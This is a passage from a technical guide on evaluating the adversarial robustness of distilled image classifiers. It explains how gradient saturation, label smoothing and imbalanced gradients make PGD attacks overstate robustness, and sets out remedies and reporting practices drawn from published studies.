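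Papernot and colleagues believed that distillation made the network smoother. They derived the rate at which its output probabilities change with the input, and showed that a higher temperature reduces this rate if the logits stay fixed. They expected the network to stay smoother after the temperature returned to 1 because the weights don't change, but said this needed further analysis.

However, a network trained at T = 100 can cancel the smoothing by learning logits that are 100 times larger, which give the same probabilities. When the temperature is set back to 1, these larger logits make the outputs extremely confident.

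Their measurements fit this explanation. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot hold 10⁻⁴⁰ at full precision, so many of these gradients had probably rounded to zero. They treated the small gradients as evidence of lower sensitivity.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

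*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) was the first paper to break the defence. It modified the few-pixel attack that the defence had stopped, dividing the logits by T before softmax, taking gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST at T = 100, the original attack reached its target 0.45% of the time. The modified one succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

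The same modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the difference doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

They also measured the logits directly. The sum of absolute logits averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one, which is about 83 times larger and close to the factor of 100 expected from the temperature.

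A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a perturbation. They minimise

the highest logit among the other classes − the logit of the chosen target class,

with a limit on how far the difference can fall below zero. This is a targeted relative of the margin loss. All three attacks reached their target on every image, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

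Fooling the distilled networks did take somewhat larger perturbations. For random target classes, the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the added value almost nil, which seems harsh for CIFAR-10, but an increase of a few tenths is far less protection than the original tests had suggested. Temperature doesn't seem to explain the difference. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the perturbation size needed.

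Taking gradients of the logits isn't enough. One version of the few-pixel attack did this and still failed on distilled networks, because it gave equal importance to changes in every logit, including those of classes with almost no chance of being predicted. Moving such a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the output, yet it could stop the attack from choosing a useful pixel. Larger logits made this problem worse. The margin loss avoids it by comparing only the logits that determine the prediction.

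Dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't always work either. Carlini and Wagner report that the defence still stopped the one-step FGSM attack after they did this, and they could not explain why. A later paper, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), reports that a simple targeted attack of the same family succeeds against defensive distillation. It is safer to try both a rescaled cross-entropy and a margin loss, and to run each for more than one step.

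According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), some of the inventors of the original defence later revised it to address gradient masking. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes that revision as a response to numerical instabilities.

### A small demonstration

*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for SecML-Torch, a library that tests the security of machine learning models, reproduces the failure with a distilled MNIST student. It runs PGD for 200 steps with no random start and a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

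| Attack on the student | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 1.00 |
| PGD with the difference between logits | 0.00 |
| Examples made by attacking the teacher with cross-entropy | 0.00 |

The demonstration uses only three images, so 1.00 means three correct answers out of three. It shows the mechanism clearly but can't show how common the problem is. The first two attacks differ only in their loss. The third works because the teacher's gradients are still usable and the adversarial examples made with them also fool the student. Without a random start, PGD never moves if the gradient on the original image is zero.

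### Overconfidence without defensive distillation

A network can become this confident without a high training temperature. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 network from another defence, which classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. An adaptive version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

To find out why, they divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD each time. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Rescaling alone made the attack far more effective, although it didn't change the classifier's decisions.

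Gradients can vanish even in networks with no defence. Mahmood and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a ballot bubble was filled in. The task is easy, and several networks assigned almost all the probability to one class. For one ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, all 1,000 test images gave a zero gradient at the first PGD step. A linear classifier trained on the same images produced no zero gradients.

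One image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 shows the problem. The gap of 97.8 should have given the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision at that size, and the computed result was zero. The exact gap at which the gradient vanishes therefore depends on the hardware and software, but it is roughly 90 to 100. A similar image with a gap of 36.6 still produced a usable gradient.

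The usual DLR loss needs at least three classes and this task had only two, so Mahmood and colleagues kept just its numerator, which is the margin loss. The results below are for a ResNet-20 trained on a harder set of ballot images:

| Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, modified DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
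| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy column would look suspicious even without the other column for comparison. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so a working attack should leave almost no correct answers.

A random start doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it moves the image only once and the gradient can also be zero at the new point.

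### When the temperature is changed after training

Raina and colleagues isolated the effect of confidence by changing only the temperature of trained language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A very low temperature made one copy of a model extremely confident, and a very high one made another copy give both classes a probability of almost exactly 50%. Neither change affected the model's decisions, so neither could have made it more robust.

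They then attacked each copy by swapping words in the reviews. In some tests they first rescaled the copy's logits, and then checked the altered reviews on the original model. They chose the temperature either by calibration, which fits the model's probabilities to the labels of a separate set of reviews, or by searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best. DDi-AT in the table is an adversarial training method whose models became overconfident during training.

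| Model | No rescaling | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20.42% | – | – |
| Same model, overconfident | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Same model, underconfident | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| DDi-AT | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |

Overconfidence nearly tripled the measured robustness, and either kind of rescaling removed almost all of the increase. Rescaling also removed most of DDi-AT's apparent advantage. The researchers traced DDi-AT's overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training, so an unusual optimiser can cause the problem even if nobody has set a temperature.

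The underconfident model is a reason to try temperatures both above and below 1. Calibration didn't help for that model, but the temperature search brought accuracy back to about the ordinary level. Some of these word-swapping attacks use only the model's probabilities, so extreme confidence can also hinder attacks that compute no gradients.

Training at a high temperature may still provide some real robustness. Raina and colleagues trained a model at a temperature of 200, without distillation, and calibrated it before the attack. Its accuracy under the same word-swapping attack was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for a similar model trained at temperature 1. They used only calibration in this comparison, so a search over temperatures might have reduced the gain.

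### How much accuracy does rounding hide?

Complete failures are easy to spot, but Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that rounding also weakens attacks slightly on many models. They compare the possible rounding error with the size of the part of the cross-entropy gradient that closes the gap between the two highest logits. The smaller this part is, the larger the relative error, which reaches 100% when the gradient rounds to zero.

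Their remedy, a loss called T-MIFPE, rescales the logits before every step of the attack. It divides them by the current gap between the two highest logits, then multiplies them by a number t chosen to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, the best value of t is about 1.28, so the gap in the earlier example would shrink from 120 to 1.28.

On the network where cross-entropy had failed in Croce and Hein's experiment, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.12% with cross-entropy and to 40.12% with T-MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy by 0.64 to 3.19 points more than cross-entropy did.

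Yu and colleagues also attribute these smaller gains to rounding, but their results don't establish this. Rescaling also changes how much weight cross-entropy gives to each wrong class, which can strengthen an attack even without rounding error. GAMA-PGD, which doesn't rescale the logits, came within 0.22 points of T-MIFPE on 13 of the 14 networks but failed completely on the saturated one, leaving accuracy at 79.69%. Rounding probably explains the 39-point difference on the saturated network, but perhaps little of the one to three points on the others.

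### Are today's distilled students at risk?

Most adversarially distilled students are probably safe from complete saturation, even when the method uses a high temperature. In defensive distillation, the teacher is also trained at temperature T, so its logits are about T times too large, and the student copies them. Adversarial distillation usually starts from a teacher trained at temperature 1. If the distillation loss divides both networks' logits by τ, a student that matches its teacher exactly has the same logit gaps as the teacher, whatever the value of τ, so Goldblum and colleagues' temperature of 30 doesn't necessarily make a student's logits 30 times larger.

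Vanishing gradients are again a risk if the code divides only the student's logits by τ. At τ = 30, the student would then need a logit gap of 120 to match a teacher's gap of 4. The student also needs large gaps if the teacher was trained at a high temperature.

Robust teachers also tend to give soft outputs. The more confident of the two teachers in Lee and Chung's experiment had an average entropy of 0.059 on images that are hard for small networks to learn robustly. An output of 99% for one class and 1% for another has almost the same entropy, 0.056, and a logit gap of only 4.6. Gaps on easier images are probably larger, but they would have to be about 20 times this size for the whole gradient to vanish.

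Zou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results on distilled students support the same conclusion. PGD lowered the ARD student's accuracy by about 33 points, so the attack clearly had usable gradients on many images. AutoAttack removed a further 4.93 points. Saturation could explain at most that further drop, but so could PGD's weaker search or the other faults of cross-entropy.

Gradients are more likely to vanish when a student is overconfident, which can happen if its teacher is very confident, if the true labels have a large weight in its loss, or if it trains for a long time on an easy task. Low-precision arithmetic is another risk, and it is relevant here because engineers often distil a network to run it on a phone. In the common 16-bit format, float16, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the whole gradient can vanish at a logit gap of about 17. An evaluator can avoid this by computing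 gradients on a 32-bit copy and testing the resulting adversarial images on the 16-bit student.

Clean-teacher divergence still has a gradient when the student's output has rounded to complete certainty in the right class and the teacher is less certain. But an attack that follows this gradient pushes the student towards the right answer, as it does whenever the student is more confident than its teacher, so switching to this loss isn't a remedy.

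### Two cheap tests

The first test is to count zero gradients. It needs only a few hundred images that the student classifies correctly, and two forward and backward passes per image for each loss:

1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient for the pixels, both at the original image and after a random start.
2. Record the share of images for which every entry is exactly zero, and the share of zero entries overall.
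3. Repeat with the margin loss. If only the cross-entropy gradient is zero, softmax is the cause. If both are zero, the problem lies earlier in the network.
4. Record the gap between the two highest logits. Gaps above about 17 are a warning in 32-bit arithmetic, even if the gradient isn't zero, because the true-class entry may already have rounded away.

The other test is a sweep over logit scale. The evaluator runs the same cross-entropy attack several times, dividing the logits by a different number each time, and checks every resulting image on the unmodified student. Croce and Hein's values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are a sensible start. The distillation temperature is also worth adding, as is a value below 1 in case the student is underconfident. An image counts as broken if the attack succeeds at any scale, because each success is a real error by the student.

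| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many zero gradients with cross-entropy, few with margin loss | Softmax has saturated | Discard the cross-entropy result at the original scale; use margin or DLR loss, or rescale the logits |
| Many zero gradients with both losses | Some earlier step blocks the gradient | Look for rounding, saturated activations or other steps without a useful derivative |
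| Few zero gradients, but accuracy falls by many points at another scale | Partial rounding, or a strong effect of scale on the weight of each wrong class | Keep the errors from every scale and compare with a margin loss |
| Few zero gradients, and accuracy changes by only a point or two | No sign of serious saturation | Keep the lower result; gradients may still point the wrong way |

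## Check for gradients that point the wrong way after soft-label training

A student can pass both tests for vanishing gradients and still look much more robust than it is. Its gradients may be nonzero and free of rounding error but lead the attack to a poor local maximum. Every small step from there lowers the loss, although a larger step within the perturbation budget would cause a misclassification. Even a consistent loss such as the margin loss doesn't prevent this, because PGD only follows the local gradient from its starting point.

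Soft training targets have caused this failure in several defences, and distillation uses soft targets. Label smoothing produces the simplest kind. It takes a share α of the label from the true class and spreads it equally over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the true class gets 0.55 and every other class gets 0.05.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that training a student on perturbed images to match its teacher's clean output is the same as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. However, the teacher's labels vary from image to image, unlike smoothed labels.

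### What label smoothing does to the logits

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derived how smoothing limits a network's logits. Let Mᵢ be the true-class logit minus the logit of wrong class i. Cross-entropy against the smoothed label is then

(α/K) · (sum of Mᵢ) + ln(1 + sum of exp(−Mᵢ)).

The second term is ordinary label cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the gaps grow. The first term rises with the gaps, so training settles where the two balance. If all the gaps are equal, this happens at

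M = ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)].

For ten classes, the logit gap is 4.5 at α = 0.1, 2.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. This fits well with Fu and colleagues' measurements, in which logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing but only from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9.

Logit gaps this small can't saturate softmax, but smoothing also pulls all the wrong-class logits towards the same value. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Imbalanced Gradients* that this shrinks the gradients of those logits with respect to the image. The attack then mostly follows the gradient of the true-class logit, which may lead it away from the nearest error.

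### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so its gradient is the sum of one term from each logit. The gradient is imbalanced when one term dominates the other and pushes the attack in a worse direction.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has one input and two classes. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 either way. They draw the example as a graph without a scale for the logits, so the numbers here are invented to match its shape:

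| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong-class logit | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Margin loss | 1.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

Moving right from 0 lowers both logits, but the true-class logit falls faster, so the margin loss rises. PGD therefore moves right and stops at 2, where the answer is still correct. The error is at −2, but the margin loss first falls on the way there. Label cross-entropy sends PGD the same way, because with two classes it always rises and falls with the margin loss.

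An attack that maximizes only the wrong-class logit moves left from the start and finds the error. A random start also works if it lands to the left of about −1, which happens a quarter of the time. On an image with thousands of pixel values, a random start can be far less likely to work.

To measure the problem on real networks, Ma and colleagues define the gradient imbalance ratio. For a single image, the calculation has four steps:

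1. Keep only the pixel values for which the two terms have gradients of opposite sign.
2. Split these into a group where the wrong-class term has the larger gradient and a group where the true-class term does.
3. In each group, add up the absolute values of the full margin gradient.
4. Divide the larger total by the smaller one.

Suppose two pixel values qualify. For the first, the wrong-class term has a gradient of 1 and the true-class term has a gradient of −4, so they sum to −3. For the second, the gradients are 2 and −1, which sum to 1. The ratio is then 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither term dominates overall.

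A high ratio is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure robustness. MART, an adversarial training method, had a higher ratio than two defences that were about 12 and 34 points less robust. The ratio describes the gradients before the attack, and the imbalance can fade after a few steps.

### Climbing the two terms separately

The remedy Ma and colleagues propose is the margin decomposition attack. Each run has 100 steps in two stages:

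1. For the first 20 steps, climb a single term. Successive restarts alternate between raising the highest wrong-class logit and lowering the true-class logit.
2. For the other 80 steps, climb the full margin loss from the point reached so far.

Both stages start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole perturbation budget in one step, and gradually reduce it to zero. The first stage effectively searches for a better starting point. Reversing the stages made the attack slightly weaker on the defence used to test this.

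They ran margin decomposition and four existing untargeted attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of 8/255. On six defences, margin decomposition reduced accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of the other four attacks. The table shows those six, with two ordinary forms of adversarial training for comparison.

| Defence | PGD | Best of the four existing attacks | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
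|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

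PGD put Adv-Interp and FeaScatter first and second among the 17 defences. Under margin decomposition they came tenth and fourteenth.

AutoAttack found more errors than margin decomposition on all eight networks. Ma and colleagues built an ensemble around their own attack, and it beat AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points. An evaluator who runs AutoAttack has therefore covered most of this problem. Margin decomposition is more useful as a quick check on a PGD result.

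The usual signs of gradient masking didn't reveal the problem. On the four defences with the largest gaps, PGD did better than a one-step attack, and with an unlimited budget it fooled the network every time. It also did better than examples transferred from another network and an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone. On images where PGD failed, 100,000 random perturbations per image caused no errors either.

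### Label smoothing as a cause

Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Bilateral, which lost 22 to 28 points between PGD and margin decomposition, all use label smoothing. To test the connection, Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without smoothing at 0.5:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
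| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing adds nearly six points to an adversarially trained model's accuracy under PGD but nothing under the stronger attack. Because only the labels changed, this is the best evidence that smoothing causes the false gain.

The explanations for the other three defences are more speculative, because Ma and colleagues didn't isolate the causes in the same way. They suggest that MMA and Sense could weaken the wrong-class gradients by stopping the training attack once it reaches a set point, and that JARN-AT1 could do so by constraining the gradients with respect to the image.

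Fu and colleagues found a far larger false gain with heavier smoothing. They trained a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.9 and no adversarial training. It classified 94.74% of unaltered test images correctly, and at 8/255 it seemed more robust than any adversarially trained network in their comparison.

| Attack on the smoothed network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% |
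| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% |
| The same 20 steps with the margin loss | 74.10% |
| Margin loss, a new target class at each of 18 restarts | 25.02% |
| Auto-PGD (adaptive step size) with cross-entropy | 6.86% |
| Margin loss, 20 restarts from deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15% |

An identical network without smoothing had 0% robust accuracy under PGD. Using more, smaller steps made PGD weaker on the smoothed network, which is itself a warning sign. On two adversarially trained networks, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by about one point.

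Fu and colleagues doubt that imbalanced gradients explain all of this, and say they haven't found the underlying cause. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference, while Auto-PGD did very well with cross-entropy. They think the starting point mattered most, then the step size, then the loss. But each of the strong attacks changed several settings at once, so the results can't establish that order.

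Transferred examples revealed this network's weakness, although they hadn't revealed the weaknesses of Ma and colleagues' four defences. Those four were also adversarially trained, which makes a network much harder to fool with examples crafted on another network. Most distilled students are adversarially trained too, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### Mask-AT: a defence built to mislead PGD

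Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, combined smoothing with a weak training attack to see how much apparent robustness they could produce. Their method, Mask-AT, has three steps:

1. Add random noise to a training image, up to several times the size of the budget.
2. Take one FGSM step and clip the result back to the budget.
3. Train on the resulting image with heavily smoothed labels. At their strongest setting, the true class keeps only 0.25.

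Smoothing raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. This false gain shrank greatly when a ten-step attack replaced the single FGSM step.

Their evaluation attack gets directions from a surrogate, a second network whose gradients work normally. It moves the attacked network's output away from its output on the clean image and towards the surrogate's output on the perturbed image. It also increases a cross-entropy loss in which the surrogate's logits rescale the attacked network's logits. The results below are for a larger network, and all three methods use smoothed labels.

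| Dataset and training | PGD, 20 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mask-AT | 74.5% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 47.5% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Mask-AT | 41.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.4% | 25.4% |

The guided attack removed 45 points from Mask-AT on CIFAR-10 and no more than 3 from the two methods that train with several attack steps. Those two used slightly lighter smoothing, at 0.5, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. This result is encouraging for ARD, RSLAD and similar methods, whose training attacks take about ten steps.

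The obvious candidate for a distilled student's surrogate is its robust teacher. Unlike the divergence losses, the attack would use the teacher by making the two models' outputs more similar on the perturbed image. Naseer and colleagues didn't try this on distilled students.

### Logit pairing, a precedent for output matching

Like distillation, logit pairing trains outputs to match, but here one network produces both, from two images. Its history is a reason for caution. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three versions:

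- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits for a clean image and for its perturbed version.
- Clean logit pairing does the same for two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes.
- Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. These figures come from targeted attacks of at most ten steps.

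Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a targeted PGD attack on the released model for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Their plots show a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network's, so the attack needed more steps. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but noted that their figures came from different, unreleased models.

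*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three versions on smaller datasets. The "default" attack is PGD with small steps and no restarts. The strongest attack used more and larger steps, with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
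|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

Clean pairing and squeezing gave almost no real protection. Adversarial pairing kept a gain of 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, far less than originally claimed. But when every training image was perturbed, adding adversarial pairing lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues think the gain may be genuine but leave open whether a stronger attack would remove it.

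But output matching doesn't always mislead PGD. TRADES also matches a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and in Ma and colleagues' results its accuracy was only 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The attack used in training may matter more. Kannan and colleagues trained their ImageNet model against targeted attacks, which give the network less exposure during training to errors towards other classes.

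### Do distilled students have this problem?

The closest evidence comes from *LTD* (low temperature distillation; Chen and Lee, 2021), which trains the student on soft labels from a non-robust teacher and adds a TRADES-style penalty for changes in the student's output under attack. The temperature applies only to the teacher. Raising it spreads the probability in the teacher's labels more evenly across classes, making them more like smoothed labels.

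| Teacher's temperature | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

At the highest temperatures, the student's robust accuracy against the training attack was close to 100%, but AutoAttack found errors on every image. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking. They didn't measure the imbalance ratio or run margin decomposition, so imbalanced gradients are only one possible cause.

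The result is a reason to be cautious about very soft teacher labels, but it doesn't apply directly to ARD. With LTD, the student has to reproduce the softened probabilities with its own unscaled logits, which forces the gaps between those logits to shrink. ARD applies its temperature to both networks, so it doesn't shrink the student's logit gaps.

A robust teacher's labels also differ from smoothed ones in a way that should help. They give more probability to the classes an image resembles, so they don't press all the wrong-class logits towards one value. Zi and colleagues compared three kinds of soft label in otherwise identical RSLAD training. The figures are from the last epoch, on CIFAR-10:

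| Source of the soft labels | PGD-TRADES | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 49.70% | 43.92% | 5.78 |
| Non-robust teacher | 46.69% | 42.08% | 4.61 |
| Robust teacher | 55.61% | 51.32% | 4.29 |

The student trained on smoothed labels was much less robust than the one trained on the robust teacher's labels, and Zi and colleagues conclude that smoothing doesn't improve robustness. PGD also overstated accuracy most for the smoothed student, but only by about 1.5 points more than for the robust teacher's student. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) reports that smoothing in another distillation method slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images and had a mixed effect on robustness.

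None of the distillation papers covered here reports an imbalance ratio or a margin decomposition result for its students, including the RSLAD paper, although Xingjun Ma co-wrote both it and *Imbalanced Gradients*. Zi and colleagues did run Square, the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack, by itself, and the RSLAD student kept 57.90% accuracy, compared with 54.24% under PGD-SAT. A student with masked gradients might have lower accuracy under Square than under PGD-SAT, but the four badly affected defences in Ma and colleagues' study passed a similar check.

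The drop from PGD to AutoAttack is an indirect test for imbalance. It was 25 to 37 points for those four defences but less than 7 for the distilled students compared earlier, so imbalance on the scale of Adv-Interp is very unlikely in those students. A milder form remains possible, since MMA, one of Ma and colleagues' six defences, lost only 6.45 points. A drop of that size could also come from cross-entropy's bias toward spread-out outputs or from PGD's weaker search.

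### What each remedy addresses

| Remedy | What it can fix | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| More restarts | A start on the wrong slope, if good starting points are fairly common | On three of the four worst defences in Ma and colleagues' study, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy by only 1.8 to 4.5 points |
| Larger steps, shrinking over the run | Small bumps and dips that trap short steps | A big step still follows the local gradient, so it can go the wrong way when one term dominates |
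| Separate loss terms | One term of the margin drowning out the other | On Adv-Interp, AutoAttack still found errors on a further 8.6% of images |
| One target class at a time | Errors towards a class that doesn't score highest at the start | With small fixed steps, this left Adv-Interp at 66.30%; with Auto-PGD and the DLR loss, it left 37.53% |

Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, weakened the attack on three of the four defences. This is probably because momentum kept the search moving in the wrong direction for longer.

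Combining the remedies works better than relying on one, and it needn't take much computing time. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two stages of margin decomposition but replaces logits with probabilities. Its loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. On 29 leading robust models, the attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. This loss passes through softmax, so the test for zero gradients should come first.

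## Run the evaluation and report it

No attack loss is reliable enough alone, so an evaluation should run several attacks on the same finished student and count every error that any of them finds. Simple attacks should come first. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as they could to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss and added complexity only when that failed, because it is easier to diagnose why a simple attack fails.

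The number of steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack uses. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, that some attacks run the model twice per step while others add restarts or internal tuning. Their benchmark instead counts each forward or backward pass through the model, so a PGD step counts as two passes.

### Fix the threat model

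The threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The norm used to limit the change matters because robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked two ResNet-18 networks from the same defence paper. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the network trained against per-pixel changes had a robust accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the other. When the limit was instead a Euclidean (L2) length of 0.5 for the whole change, it had the lower robust accuracy, 65.7% compared with 77.1%.

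The size of the budget can also change how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the per-pixel budget on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places. Most of the evaluation can stay at 8/255, but running one attack at half and double that budget shows whether a model's lead depends on the chosen value.

Most robustness claims are about white-box attackers, who know the architecture, the weights and anything else they need. For a distilled student, this should include the teacher. Giving the attacker the teacher cannot raise the measured accuracy, as long as the evaluation also keeps the attacks on the student alone. When a company keeps its student's weights secret but the teacher is public, transferred and query-based attacks show what an outsider could do, while white-box attacks still give the better estimate of how many errors exist.

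### Choose the checkpoint on held-out data

A student's robust accuracy often peaks partway through training and then falls, so the result depends on which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the evaluator attacks. The simplest fair method is to hold out about 1,000 training images, attack them after each epoch, and select the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. With 20-step PGD, this adds about 4% to the compute for an epoch that trains on the remaining 49,000 images with a ten-step attack.

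Selecting a checkpoint on the test images inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck. If 20 checkpoints were equally robust and their measurement errors on 10,000 images were independent, the best score would be about 0.9 points too high. The real bias is smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints fail on many of the same images, but published leads are often no larger than this.

The attack used to select checkpoints also has to be strong enough that it doesn't favor models with gradient masking. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), one network trained on single-step attacks kept 73% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0% under PGD. Selecting checkpoints with the single-step attack would have favored that network over a robust one.

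### Start with PGD on two losses

Label cross-entropy makes the result comparable with published results, and the margin loss avoids cross-entropy's bias toward spread-out outputs. A reasonable setting is 100 steps from each of five random starts, which takes 1,000 passes per image for each loss.

Running an attack for too few steps can hide a defence's complete failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that its inventors had tested with ten steps of PGD. On 100 images, its accuracy was 48% under the original attack and 0% when Pintor's team ran 100 steps.

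A good first choice for a fixed step size is ε/4, which is 2/255 at the usual budget of ε = 8/255. Among the versions of PGD that Croce and Hein compared, the one with momentum and this step size most often gave the lowest accuracy for each of the three losses.

To check for convergence, the evaluator can plot the highest loss found so far against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. A flat curve doesn't guarantee that the attack has found the highest possible loss, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off below the loss that a better search reaches.

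### Keep every error the attack passes

An attack can find an image that the student misclassifies but end on one that it classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues call this silent success, and found it on 23% of images for one defence and 33% for another. The PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

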